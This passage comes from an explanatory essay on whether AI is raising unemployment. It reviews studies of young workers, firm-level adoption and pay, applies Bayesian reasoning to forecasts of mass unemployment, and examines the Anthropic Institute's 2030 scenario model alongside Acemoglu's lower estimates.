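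This result is less decisive than it looks, because their interest-rate term lets exposed occupations react to rates in their own way and so absorbs anything else that hit those occupations while rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used estimates of how strongly each occupation had reacted to interest rates before 2020, and their 18-point difference barely changed. But those estimates mostly capture rate sensitivity in goods industries such as construction.

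The timing of the decline may be more informative than either regression. In the ADP data, young people in exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic. By mid-2020 their relative position was 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the fall continued while interest rates levelled off and then declined. Forces that predate ChatGPT can therefore explain the start of the decline, but they explain the last three years less well.

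The two teams also measure different things. New graduates who have never held a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a fall in junior hiring would barely show up in the claims data. Frank and colleagues therefore turned to 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already taking fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had before ChatGPT launched. The recent classes were also getting fewer well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the job market had weakened broadly for graduates. The profiles cover job starts only through December 2024, again before much of the widening in the payroll data.

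Frank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's launch is a poor dividing line because AI had been improving steadily for years. They are probably right. Since 2019 the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months, and since 2024 about every three months. But if AI's influence on employers built up gradually, nobody should expect a sudden break in December 2022, and the lack of one doesn't rule out AI as a cause of later changes in the labour market.

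### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

All these comparisons rest on exposure to AI and don't show whether employers use it. Danish data come much closer to measuring actual use. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They asked whether workers used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. They then used Denmark's official registers to track each respondent's monthly pay and hours up to December 2024.

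Early-career employment had declined in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but it had declined just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots. At workplaces that did, the early-career share of staff fell by at most a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of a total decline of about 0.6 points. Humlum and Vestergaard also ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2 percent, and found no effects even among people who used chatbots every day.

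This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the young workers' troubles, but comparing two groups of firms can't reveal an effect that both share. If an accounting firm stopped recruiting because its partners expected AI to do junior work in two years, but it had not yet encouraged staff to use chatbots, its unfilled jobs would count on the non-adopters' side. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such hiring freezes would hide an effect. They give reasons to think that spillovers between firms are small, including that 99.5 percent of workers who don't use chatbots report no effect on their earnings. The data are also two years old, from a time when most workers were using AI to draft and look things up.

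An American comparison of firms gives the opposite result. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, whose work is described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised generative-AI roles. Such firms are probably unusual in other ways, and many firms use chatbots without advertising for such roles. The Danish measure is better, though it comes from a smaller country.

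The Danish survey also offers early evidence on whether people will do the new work that AI creates, which matters because that work can make up for lost jobs only if people do it. So far, they do. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology, as had about 17 percent of users whose employers promoted it. Some of those tasks involved checking AI output, and they may not last if the systems become more reliable.

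### Pay

Pay has risen in the industries most exposed to AI, though it ought to be falling along with employment if AI were simply replacing people. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that employment in the most exposed tenth of industries had shrunk by 1 percent since autumn 2022, while national employment had grown by about 2.5 percent. Weekly pay in those industries had risen 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. Some of that increase may come from firms that stopped recruiting juniors, which raises average pay without giving anybody a rise.

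Across 205 occupations, Davis found no relation between exposure to AI and pay growth until he accounted for the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation out-earn new ones. Where the premium is zero, pay growth is 0.28 percentage points a year slower for each standard deviation of exposure. Where it is very high, as it is for lawyers, greater exposure goes with slightly faster pay growth. Davis suggests that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer employers, and makes practical experience more valuable. The effects are small, and they are correlations.

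Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reach a gloomier conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They classed occupations by recorded use of Claude instead of theoretical exposure, and estimated that real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations fell 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Service workers and the lowest-paid quarter fared worst, while top earners showed no significant change. The direction fits Davis's finding, since low-paid jobs often have low experience premiums. But low-paid service work is an odd place to find AI's largest effect. Pay at the bottom had also risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, and a return to normal growth would produce much the same figures.

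### Unemployment in the newest figures

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, examines the broader question of whether the mix of occupations has changed. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the most vulnerable occupations should make up a shrinking share of employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

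This method would catch a collapse but could easily miss the gap among young workers. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds held 7.4 percent of jobs in November 2022, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, so this group made up only about 4 in every 100 workers. Across all ages, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that employment has since grown 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed fifth, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

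In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco, also at the Dallas Fed, estimate how much the young workers' gap could affect the national unemployment rate. Using the government's monthly household survey up to September 2025, they calculate that the rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher even if every job lost among young workers in exposed occupations had left someone unemployed.

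They also point out a flaw in using unemployment by occupation to look for workers harmed by AI. The survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, so a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and used to wait tables counts as an unemployed waiter. McCrory's finding in July that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude is open to this objection. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory also pointed to employment among people of prime working age, which doesn't depend on anyone's last job and was near its highest in decades.

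Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, largely avoid the problem by grouping people by age and education. They compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant rise. The rate was nearly two points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching, but this wider measure hadn't risen significantly either. Many graduates enter the job market in summer, so a severe AI shock ought to be visible then, but the survey's sampling error could still hide a moderate one.

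The newest study, Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 9 November 2026), reports that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI's capabilities, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not leaving their jobs any faster. This conflicts with McCrory's result, perhaps because Kaymak measured what AI can do and McCrory measured what people use Claude for. It is consistent with the ADP study's finding that the problem is in hiring. Even if Kaymak is right about the difference between occupations, national unemployment is still low.

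AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career in exposed occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and AI may not be the main reason for the difficulty. Nobody has found that AI has reduced overall employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast, and wrote in August that they do not know whether the gap will widen, settle or close.

### How far calm data should move a forecast

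Suppose a forecaster put 14 percent on an extreme path, in which AI drives US unemployment to 10 percent or more by about 2030, before seeing any data from 2025 and 2026. Unemployment then stays below 5 percent. If such calm is 0.8 times as likely on the extreme path as otherwise, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.14 × 0.8) ÷ (0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86) = 0.112 ÷ 0.972 = 11.5 percent.

Two quiet years in the labour market lower the probability of the extreme case by only two and a half percentage points, because the extreme path also predicted little disruption in those years. In models that trace automation through to unemployment, the fast and slow paths look much alike until about 2027. If both predict a calm 2026, observing one does little to distinguish them, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

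A ratio like 0.8 comes from splitting the extreme path into versions in which trouble is obvious by the end of 2026 and versions in which it comes later. Calm data rule out the early versions but not the late ones, so the ratio is the share of the extreme path's probability that was on the late versions beforehand.

| Share of the extreme path that had obvious trouble by the end of 2026 | Ratio | 14 percent becomes |
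|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 14.0% |
| One eighth | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| One fifth | 0.8 | 11.5% |
| Half | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Nine tenths | 0.1 | 1.6% |

People also say "the effects come later" when a prediction has failed, so the reply needs testing. One test is whether the forecaster gave the late date before or after the quiet years. Amodei named his window in advance. If he had spread his probability evenly over it, from May 2026 to May 2030, only an eighth of that probability would fall before the end of November 2026, so calm until then would be very weak evidence against his forecast. Someone who predicted in 2024 that mass unemployment would arrive by 2026 belongs in the bottom row of the table. That person may now predict 2029, but that is a new forecast and needs its own justification.

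If calm in 2026 was equally likely on both paths, as the reply claims, then so was trouble, and the forecaster can't cite the 19 percent gap among young workers as a sign of what is coming. People who dismiss the quiet unemployment rate but point to struggling graduates are counting only the evidence they like. If calm was instead 0.8 times as likely on the extreme path as on the ordinary one, trouble could be much stronger evidence than calm. Suppose calm had a 95 percent chance on the ordinary path and a 76 percent chance on the extreme one. Trouble then had a 5 percent chance on the ordinary path and a 24 percent chance on the extreme one, and seeing it would have raised the forecaster's probability of the extreme path from 14 percent to 44 percent.

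Finally, forecasters cannot say indefinitely that it is too early for the data to show an effect. Suppose a forecaster gives the extreme case a 14 percent chance and thinks that, if it is coming, there is a one-fifth chance its job losses will have begun by the end of 2026 and a three-fifths chance by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without such losses, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 6 percent. If the estimate would still be 14 percent then and in 2030, no labour-market data could change the forecaster's view.

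For a forecaster who hasn't ruled it out in this way, the young workers' gap is somewhat more likely if the extreme path is under way, because Amodei and others expected the damage to begin with junior hiring. The gap also fits slower, milder effects of AI and explanations unrelated to AI. If it is 1.25 times as likely on the extreme path, it cancels the 0.8 and the forecaster is back at 14 percent. That seems about right for the evidence so far, which should have moved people a few points in one direction or the other.

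A forecaster who arrived at 14 percent in autumn 2026, knowing that unemployment was low, has presumably already allowed for that, so multiplying the estimate by 0.8 would count the low unemployment twice.

### Readings that would move the odds a lot

A reading is informative when one path makes it much more likely than the other does. If something happened that was five times as likely on the extreme path, 11.5 percent would jump to 39. These are the best candidates, with thresholds that are matters of judgement:

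| Indicator | Latest reading | What would raise the odds sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Workers leaving or losing exposed jobs | Separation rates below their 2022 level | A rise lasting several quarters, with no rise in other occupations |
| Experienced workers | Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths up about 10 percent since November 2022 | A fall while less exposed jobs grow |
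| Unemployment and output together | Unemployment at 4.0 percent, no break in productivity growth | Unemployment up a point or more in a year while output speeds up |
| Firms that use AI against firms that don't | No difference in Denmark up to December 2024 | Adopters cutting total hours in data from 2026 or later |
| Pay of experienced staff in exposed jobs | Steady or rising | Two years of falling real pay |

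Unemployment and output may be the most useful measures to look at together. In an ordinary recession, people lose jobs because spending falls, so output falls too. If AI systems were doing the work instead, output would keep growing while unemployment rose. Slow recoveries can look a little like this, but a large rise in unemployment during a boom would be very strange if AI were not causing mass job loss.

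There are far more experienced workers than young ones, so a gap confined to 22- to 25-year-olds can't produce 10 percent unemployment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees muted signs of a similar pattern up to age 34, so the next age group up is the natural one to watch.

Some dramatic-sounding indicators are of little use for forecasting. The Lab also tracks 12 measures that should change if AI set off explosive economic growth, and as of May 2026 it found strong evidence in two, mild evidence in three and none in seven. One of the two is capital's share of national income, but that share has been rising for a long time and would probably have kept rising without AI, so its likelihood ratio is near 1.

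Good news could also be informative. If the gap among young workers closed while AI use at work kept growing, the case that AI caused the gap would be much weaker. A repeat of the Danish study with data from 2026, after two more years of better systems, would be even stronger evidence. If it again found no difference between firms, and that result was half as likely on the extreme path as otherwise, the forecaster at 11.5 percent should drop to about 6 percent.

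## Working out how much unemployment a given amount of automation causes

No country has yet automated a large share of its office work, so economists can't measure the effect on unemployment from past data. They estimate it with models, and most recent models represent a job as a set of tasks.

### From tasks to jobs

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses a nurse as its example. AI could chart her patients' vital signs and order the ward's supplies without her, which is automation. It could also help her draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation. It can't bathe a patient, but it could create new work, such as checking how well an AI system triages new arrivals.

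Suppose an insurance company has 100 claims handlers. AI starts to settle 30 of every 100 claims alone, which leaves work for 70 people. Insurance gets cheaper, so customers buy 10 percent more of it, and the company needs 77 handlers. Another 5 do a new task, handling appeals against the AI's decisions. That makes 82 handlers, and the other 18 need different jobs. Those jobs may well exist, because customers who pay less for insurance have more to spend on restaurants and home repairs.

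How much unemployment results depends on how long the 18 take to find them. If the company sheds them evenly over a year and each searches for three months, four or five are out of work at any one time. If each searches for a year, the number climbs to 18. For a whole economy, once the flow is steady, the rule is roughly

rise in the unemployment rate = share of the labour force displaced each year × average search in years.

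This is a quick way to check any forecast. To raise US unemployment from 4 to 10 percent, automation would have to displace 9 percent of the labour force every year (6 ÷ ⅔), or about 15 million people, if they took eight months to find new jobs. If they took two years, it would have to displace 3 percent a year, or about 5 million people.

### Why the damage can fall on pay or on jobs

How much unemployment a given amount of automation causes depends partly on how far pay falls. Suppose a city has 100 bookkeepers and AI leaves enough work for 80 at their current pay. If pay drops far enough, employers will keep all 100, with some doing work that wasn't worth paying for before. If pay stays the same, employers will keep 80 and the other 20 will have to look for other work.

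Real labour markets fall somewhere between these cases. Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff in dollar terms, so their real pay falls mainly when inflation outpaces raises, which can take years. Pay for new hires adjusts much faster, and displaced workers who find new jobs typically accept 10 to 20 percent less.

Some models rule out unemployment by assumption. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes a fixed workforce and a wage that always adjusts until everyone has a job, so displacement in its model moves tasks to machines without changing the number of people in work. That is a reasonable simplification for studying tax revenue, the paper's subject, but it is not evidence that AI won't cause unemployment.

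Employers can also shrink a workforce without dismissing anyone. In the simulations of *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI systems compete with people for vacancies and win them because they don't have to spend time searching for jobs. When AI costs about as much as a worker, dismissals stop and all the displacement comes from AI filling vacancies. This resembles the pattern among young workers in the American payroll data.

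### The Anthropic Institute's model

The fullest public attempt to put numbers on the whole chain is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 working paper that models the US economy month by month up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it, and all five economists who wrote it, including McCrory, worked with Anthropic. The company sells the technology in question, and records of how people use Claude supply one of the starting values. Anthropic's page thanks eighteen economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, for comments on an early draft, but the company did not ask outside reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

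The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which make up 62.4 percent of employment. The other covers all remaining jobs, such as construction, cleaning and driving. AI affects only the cognitive group, so people who lose jobs there mostly have to find work in the other one. Without AI, unemployment stays at 3.8 percent and the economy grows by 2 percent a year.

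Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them. These settings differ:

| Setting | Meaning | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | Share of the economy's tasks that AI could do or assist with | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | Share of the occasions on which people do those tasks that actually involve AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
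| Gain per task | Output for the same cost when AI is used | 1.35 to 1.57 times | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share automated | Part of AI use in which AI works alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks | New human tasks for each task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of switching | How far a search in the other group counts, compared with a search by someone from that group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
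| Speed of hiring | Share of unmet need for staff that growing occupations advertise each month | – | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying the share of tasks AI can affect by its diffusion gives the share of all work that AI performs or assists. That share was 1.4 percent in mid-2026. By 2030 it reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario (doubling about every 28 months), 12 percent in the substantial one (every 14 months) and 30 percent in the extreme one (every 9 or 10 months). Over the next two years, tracking this share will reveal more about which path the economy is on than tracking the unemployment rate.

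Some settings have better support than others, and the 2030 values are assumptions. The starting figure for diffusion draws on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues lowered it to 10 percent because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work. For the share automated, they note that users hand over a task in about half of the conversations in Claude's chat service, compared with three quarters of the use through other companies' software. For new tasks, they cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and ran at about half that rate over the next thirty years.

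The ease of switching between cognitive and other occupations is estimated from jobseekers' moves between 2010 and 2019. Among those who found work, 19 percent of people from cognitive occupations took a job outside that group, and 11 percent of people from other occupations moved into it. The odds are 0.23 and 0.12, and the square root of their product is 0.17. A lower figure may be more accurate for people displaced by AI. Only 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who found work left cognitive occupations, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers, and switching is probably harder when many people try it at once.

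At the start of 2030 the three scenarios look like this:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with the path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
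| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Pay rises for workers outside the cognitive group because people buy more of everything as the economy grows richer, and AI doesn't make these workers' labor cheaper. If AI speeds up the design and permitting of buildings, for example, construction workers still have to build them.

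In the substantial scenario, the economy would grow faster than in any year of the 1990s boom, yet unemployment would be only 4.6 percent, lower than in most years since 1948. So people can expect AI to transform the economy without expecting mass unemployment. The scenario could also happen with few layoffs. In a normal month, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave a job and become unemployed, which adds up to more than 7 percent a year. Employers could reduce cognitive employment by 3.9 percent over three and a half years by leaving some of those jobs unfilled.

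Unemployment grows faster than displacement. In the substantial scenario, according to Anthropic's page, about 2.5 percent of all workers lose a cognitive job by 2030, but most of them (1.8 percent of all workers) have already found work in the other group. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact...* (2026) reported that in the extreme scenario nearly 14 percent lose a job to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. Displacement is between five and six times as large in the extreme scenario, but the rise in unemployment is ten times as large (8.1 points against 0.8) because each displaced person also takes longer to find work.

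The extreme scenario would meet the first half of the checkable version of Amodei's warning, which requires 10 percent unemployment by May 2030. It would probably meet the second half too, since unemployment in the model rises most in the occupations that AI affects. But no version of the model that Korinek and colleagues report has national unemployment near 20 percent, the top of Amodei's range, in 2030.

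### Testing the assumption about pay

The three scenarios share an assumption about how fast cognitive pay falls. At any time there is some lower wage at which employers would keep every cognitive worker. In the main version, half of the gap between actual pay and that wage remains after a year. Korinek and colleagues then reran the extreme scenario with the same AI and different speeds of adjustment:

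| Gap remaining after a year | None | 50% (main version) | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Other pay compared with no AI | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

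In a scenario in which AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, unemployment ends up below its normal level if pay is fully flexible, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they otherwise would have. If pay is very rigid, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work, and those who keep their jobs are slightly better off than they would be without AI.

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how AI would progress could not say whether unemployment would be 3 or 15 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't agree on how quickly pay adjusts. Evidence on people who stay in their jobs points to pay rigidity of about 90 percent, which would put unemployment at 15 percent. Evidence on people who change jobs points to much more flexible pay. They chose 50 percent because a large, visible and permanent shock tends to break down resistance to pay cuts, and pay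 cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. The choice matters much less in the substantial scenario, where moving from 50 to 90 percent raises unemployment only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

The supply of capital matters in a similar way, mainly for wages. If companies can easily build data centres and equipment, competition among the owners passes most of AI's gains on to workers. If chips and buildings are scarce, the owners can charge more for them. In the main version, a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital increases the supply by 3 percent. If it increases the supply by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher.

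### What has to go right, or wrong, for the extreme result

In the model, the number of people who must leave cognitive work depends on a fairly simple sum. To a first approximation, the other occupations need to grow by

(1 − new tasks) × share automated × AI's share of work + ½ × gain × (1 − share automated) × AI's share of work.

The first part is work that moves to machines, less the new tasks that people take up. The second is labour that AI saves when it assists somebody. The half is there because Korinek and colleagues assume that when a task gets cheaper, customers buy enough extra to use up half the labour saved. The gain enters as a logarithm, which is 0.45 in the substantial scenario. That scenario gives

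0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 + ½ × 0.45 × 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.074.

The other occupations must grow by about 7.4 percent. Because they are 0.6 times the size of the cognitive group, that group must shrink by about 4.5 percent. It shrinks by 3.9 percent in the full simulation, which allows for delays and counts only from mid-2026.

The exact version of the same equation shows how much each setting contributes to the extreme result. The table below starts with every setting at its extreme value and moves one at a time back to its modest value:

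| Setting returned to its modest value | How far cognitive employment must eventually fall |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Gain per task (1.35 times instead of 2.2) | 23% |
| Share automated (50% instead of 90%) | 15% |
| New tasks (0.5 instead of 0) | 10% |
| Tasks affected (20% instead of 50%) | 8% |
| Diffusion (20% instead of 60%) | 6% |

If companies adopt AI slowly, or if AI creates new human work at the rate of recent decades, displacement falls by at least half, even when every other assumption is extreme. The size of the saving per task affects how much richer everyone else gets, but it hardly affects how many people have to move to other work, because workers lose all the wages for an automated task whether the saving is 5 percent or 50.

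For 12 percent unemployment, then, all of the following have to be true by 2030:

- AI can do or assist with half of the economy's tasks, which is about 80 percent of cognitive work.
- People use it for 60 percent of that work, up from 10 percent in mid-2026.
- In nine cases out of ten, it works alone.
- It creates essentially no new tasks for people in cognitive jobs.
- Moving to another kind of work is about four times as hard as it was in the 2010s.
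- Cognitive pay adjusts slowly.

These conditions are linked. AI good enough to do 80 percent of cognitive work would also be good at working alone and at doing new tasks, so accepting the first condition should make several others easier to believe. Diffusion depends least on the others, since companies can be slow to adopt even excellent software. According to Anthropic's page, the scenario would likely require both quick adoption and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Some of the outside reviewers thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated what is already visible in the data.

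Each month, growing occupations advertise half of the posts they need to fill in the extreme scenario, compared with a tenth in the modest one. If building firms and hospitals recruited at the slower rate in the extreme scenario too, people would wait longer for jobs and unemployment would be even higher.

### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also ran the model using the public's expectations. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how independently it would work and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

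The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. They expect about half of that use to be automation, and a displaced worker to spend about eight months looking for work instead of the usual three. The researchers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent. The middle half of the unemployment results ran from about 4 to 6 percent. Anthropic's page gives rounder figures of 10 percent for GDP and around 5 percent for unemployment. About one respondent in ten held views in line with the extreme scenario.

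The 4.6 percent unemployment figure was calculated from the survey answers, not forecast by any respondent. The calculation also depends on settings that respondents weren't asked about, including new tasks and the speed of pay adjustment. Korinek and colleagues fixed these at the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the results towards that scenario. People also seem to rate AI's abilities higher in general than in their own jobs. The median cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks put 71 percent of cognitive work within AI's reach by 2030, but the median answer about their own working hours was 27 percent.

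### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list many omissions, and not all of them push the same way:

| Left out | Effect on unemployment in 2030 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker spending by people who lose work or fear losing it | Higher | The shops and builders who might hire them sell less |
| Recessions and financial trouble | Higher | Growing occupations stop hiring just when displaced workers need them |
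| Robotics | Higher, probably more so after 2030 | Machines enter the jobs that displaced office workers move into |
| AI speeding up its own improvement | Higher | Automation arrives sooner |
| The data-centre building boom | Lower while it lasts | Construction adds jobs |
| People who stop looking for work | Lower, with no more people in work | The official rate doesn't count them |
| Government policy | Either way | Retraining and public spending shorten searches, and badly designed support could lengthen them |

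Weaker spending is probably the most important omission, because it could turn a moderate shock into a large one. In the insurance example, the 18 displaced handlers found work because customers spent their savings elsewhere. If thousands of office workers in the same city cut back on meals out because they fear for their jobs, restaurants hire fewer people. This can't happen in the model, where prices and demand always adjust. In the real economy, the Federal Reserve might not be able to prevent it. In *Transformative AI*, slides for a Bank of England talk, Korinek (2026) called monetary policy a blunt instrument against a shortfall in demand concentrated in some sectors and preferred taxes and public spending.

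Robotics matters because the model relies heavily on physical work to absorb displaced workers. In the extreme scenario, pay for physical work rises by a third, which would give companies a strong reason to automate it. Korinek's slides list robots that devalue physical labour among the developments to expect "soon". The working paper stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out such robots.

Politics could also slow the adoption of AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points to opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development, both of which the scenarios leave out. If either succeeded, diffusion would be lower, and the table of settings shows how much that would reduce displacement.

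In the model, everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work. If many gave up instead, the official unemployment rate in a real extreme scenario could be well below 11.9 percent with just as few people working.

Some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, which is the Jevons argument that Amodei made in May 2026. Korinek and colleagues assume that customers won't buy enough extra to absorb the labour saved, but concede that estimates of this response vary widely. If customers respond more strongly, the second part of their sum turns negative, and AI that assists people adds cognitive jobs. But that part is small whenever AI mostly works alone. The model also has only two groups of occupations, so it can't show lawyers gaining jobs while bookkeepers lose them, which may well happen.

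### Acemoglu's smaller numbers

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. It starts from the same idea of tasks. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on each. He estimated that AI could profitably perform only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years, as MIT Sloan summarises it. An anonymous-looking but useful reply, *contra acemoglu on ai*, puts the resulting productivity gain at about 0.06 percent a year. Over ten years that is 0.6 percent, which implies an average saving of around 12 percent on each affected task (0.6 ÷ 5). After allowing for extra investment, GDP would be 1.1 to 1.6 percent higher at the end of the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the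 economics of AI?*

That is close to the modest scenario, in which unemployment barely moves. Korinek and colleagues' formula for productivity is also a version of Hulten's theorem, so the disagreement is mostly about the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* makes the same point about the 2024 estimates by Acemoglu and by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which differ widely despite using the same formula.

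In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu still expects AI to be able to replace less than 5 percent of work completely over the next ten years. He argues that AI is far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and that companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. He gives the example of the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. After corporate takeovers, compatibility problems and a poor fit with the market, consumers got little from the technology for two decades.

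His premise about AI's abilities looks weaker than it did in 2024, since the length of task that models can complete has been doubling every few months. But that measure is based on tasks a model finishes half the time, and an employer who wants to replace a person needs a much higher success rate. His argument about adoption holds up better. Korinek and colleagues' figure of 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026 is close to the 1.25 percent expected if the share rose in a straight line from zero in 2024 to 5 percent in 2034. The match is loose, because their figure includes work in which AI only assists and reflects the use of a single company's models. A figure this low would also fit the early part of a much steeper curve.

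A small effect on GDP isn't necessarily good news for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technologies for machines that are just good enough to replace people but save employers very little money. Customers then have little extra to spend, and the displaced workers still need other jobs. Korinek and colleagues modeled such a case by combining the reach and adoption of the substantial scenario with the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and switching, and by assuming that capital is scarce. GDP in 2030 was 7.2 percent above the path without AI, while workers' total income was lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Acemoglu doubts that anybody knows where AI's new tasks for people will come from, and his forecast is mild because he expects automation to be slow.

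### Whether people would always find paid work

Even if AI became better than people at everything, many economists would still expect people to have paid work because of comparative advantage, the idea David Ricardo used to explain why countries gain from trade. Korinek and colleagues use it to determine who does each task. In their rule, a worker keeps a task if the machine's advantage at it is smaller than the extra cost of using the machine.

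Suppose an AI system can review 100 contracts an hour or, with a robot, do 10 home repairs, while a person can review one contract or do one repair. If a contract review sells for $2, an hour of the system's time is worth $200, so nobody will use it for repairs unless each one brings in at least $20. A person can charge slightly less and earn nearly $20 an hour, compared with $2 for reviewing contracts. As long as the system's time is scarce, its owners will leave people the work where the system's advantage is smallest.

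The argument shows that people can find work at some wage, but not that they could live on it. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but the work they could still do was worth less than their feed. Suppose companies build so much AI capacity that a contract review costs 10 cents. An hour of machine time is now worth $10 and a robot repair costs $1, so the person's pay falls to about $1 an hour. That dollar still buys ten contract reviews, as $20 did before. But it buys less of anything that needs a lot of energy, and far less housing, because machines can't make more land. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek expects such a split, in which the relative price of human labour may fall while energy, food and housing may become more expensive.

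Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that wages depend on whether labour is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and population growth kept wages near subsistence. Once machines were plentiful, labour became scarce, and wages rose about twentyfold along with output. If machines can do everything people can, and factories can make more of those machines, labour is no longer scarce. His equation for output adds machines to workers as if they were the same thing, which assumes that robots match people at physical work soon after AI matches them at mental work.

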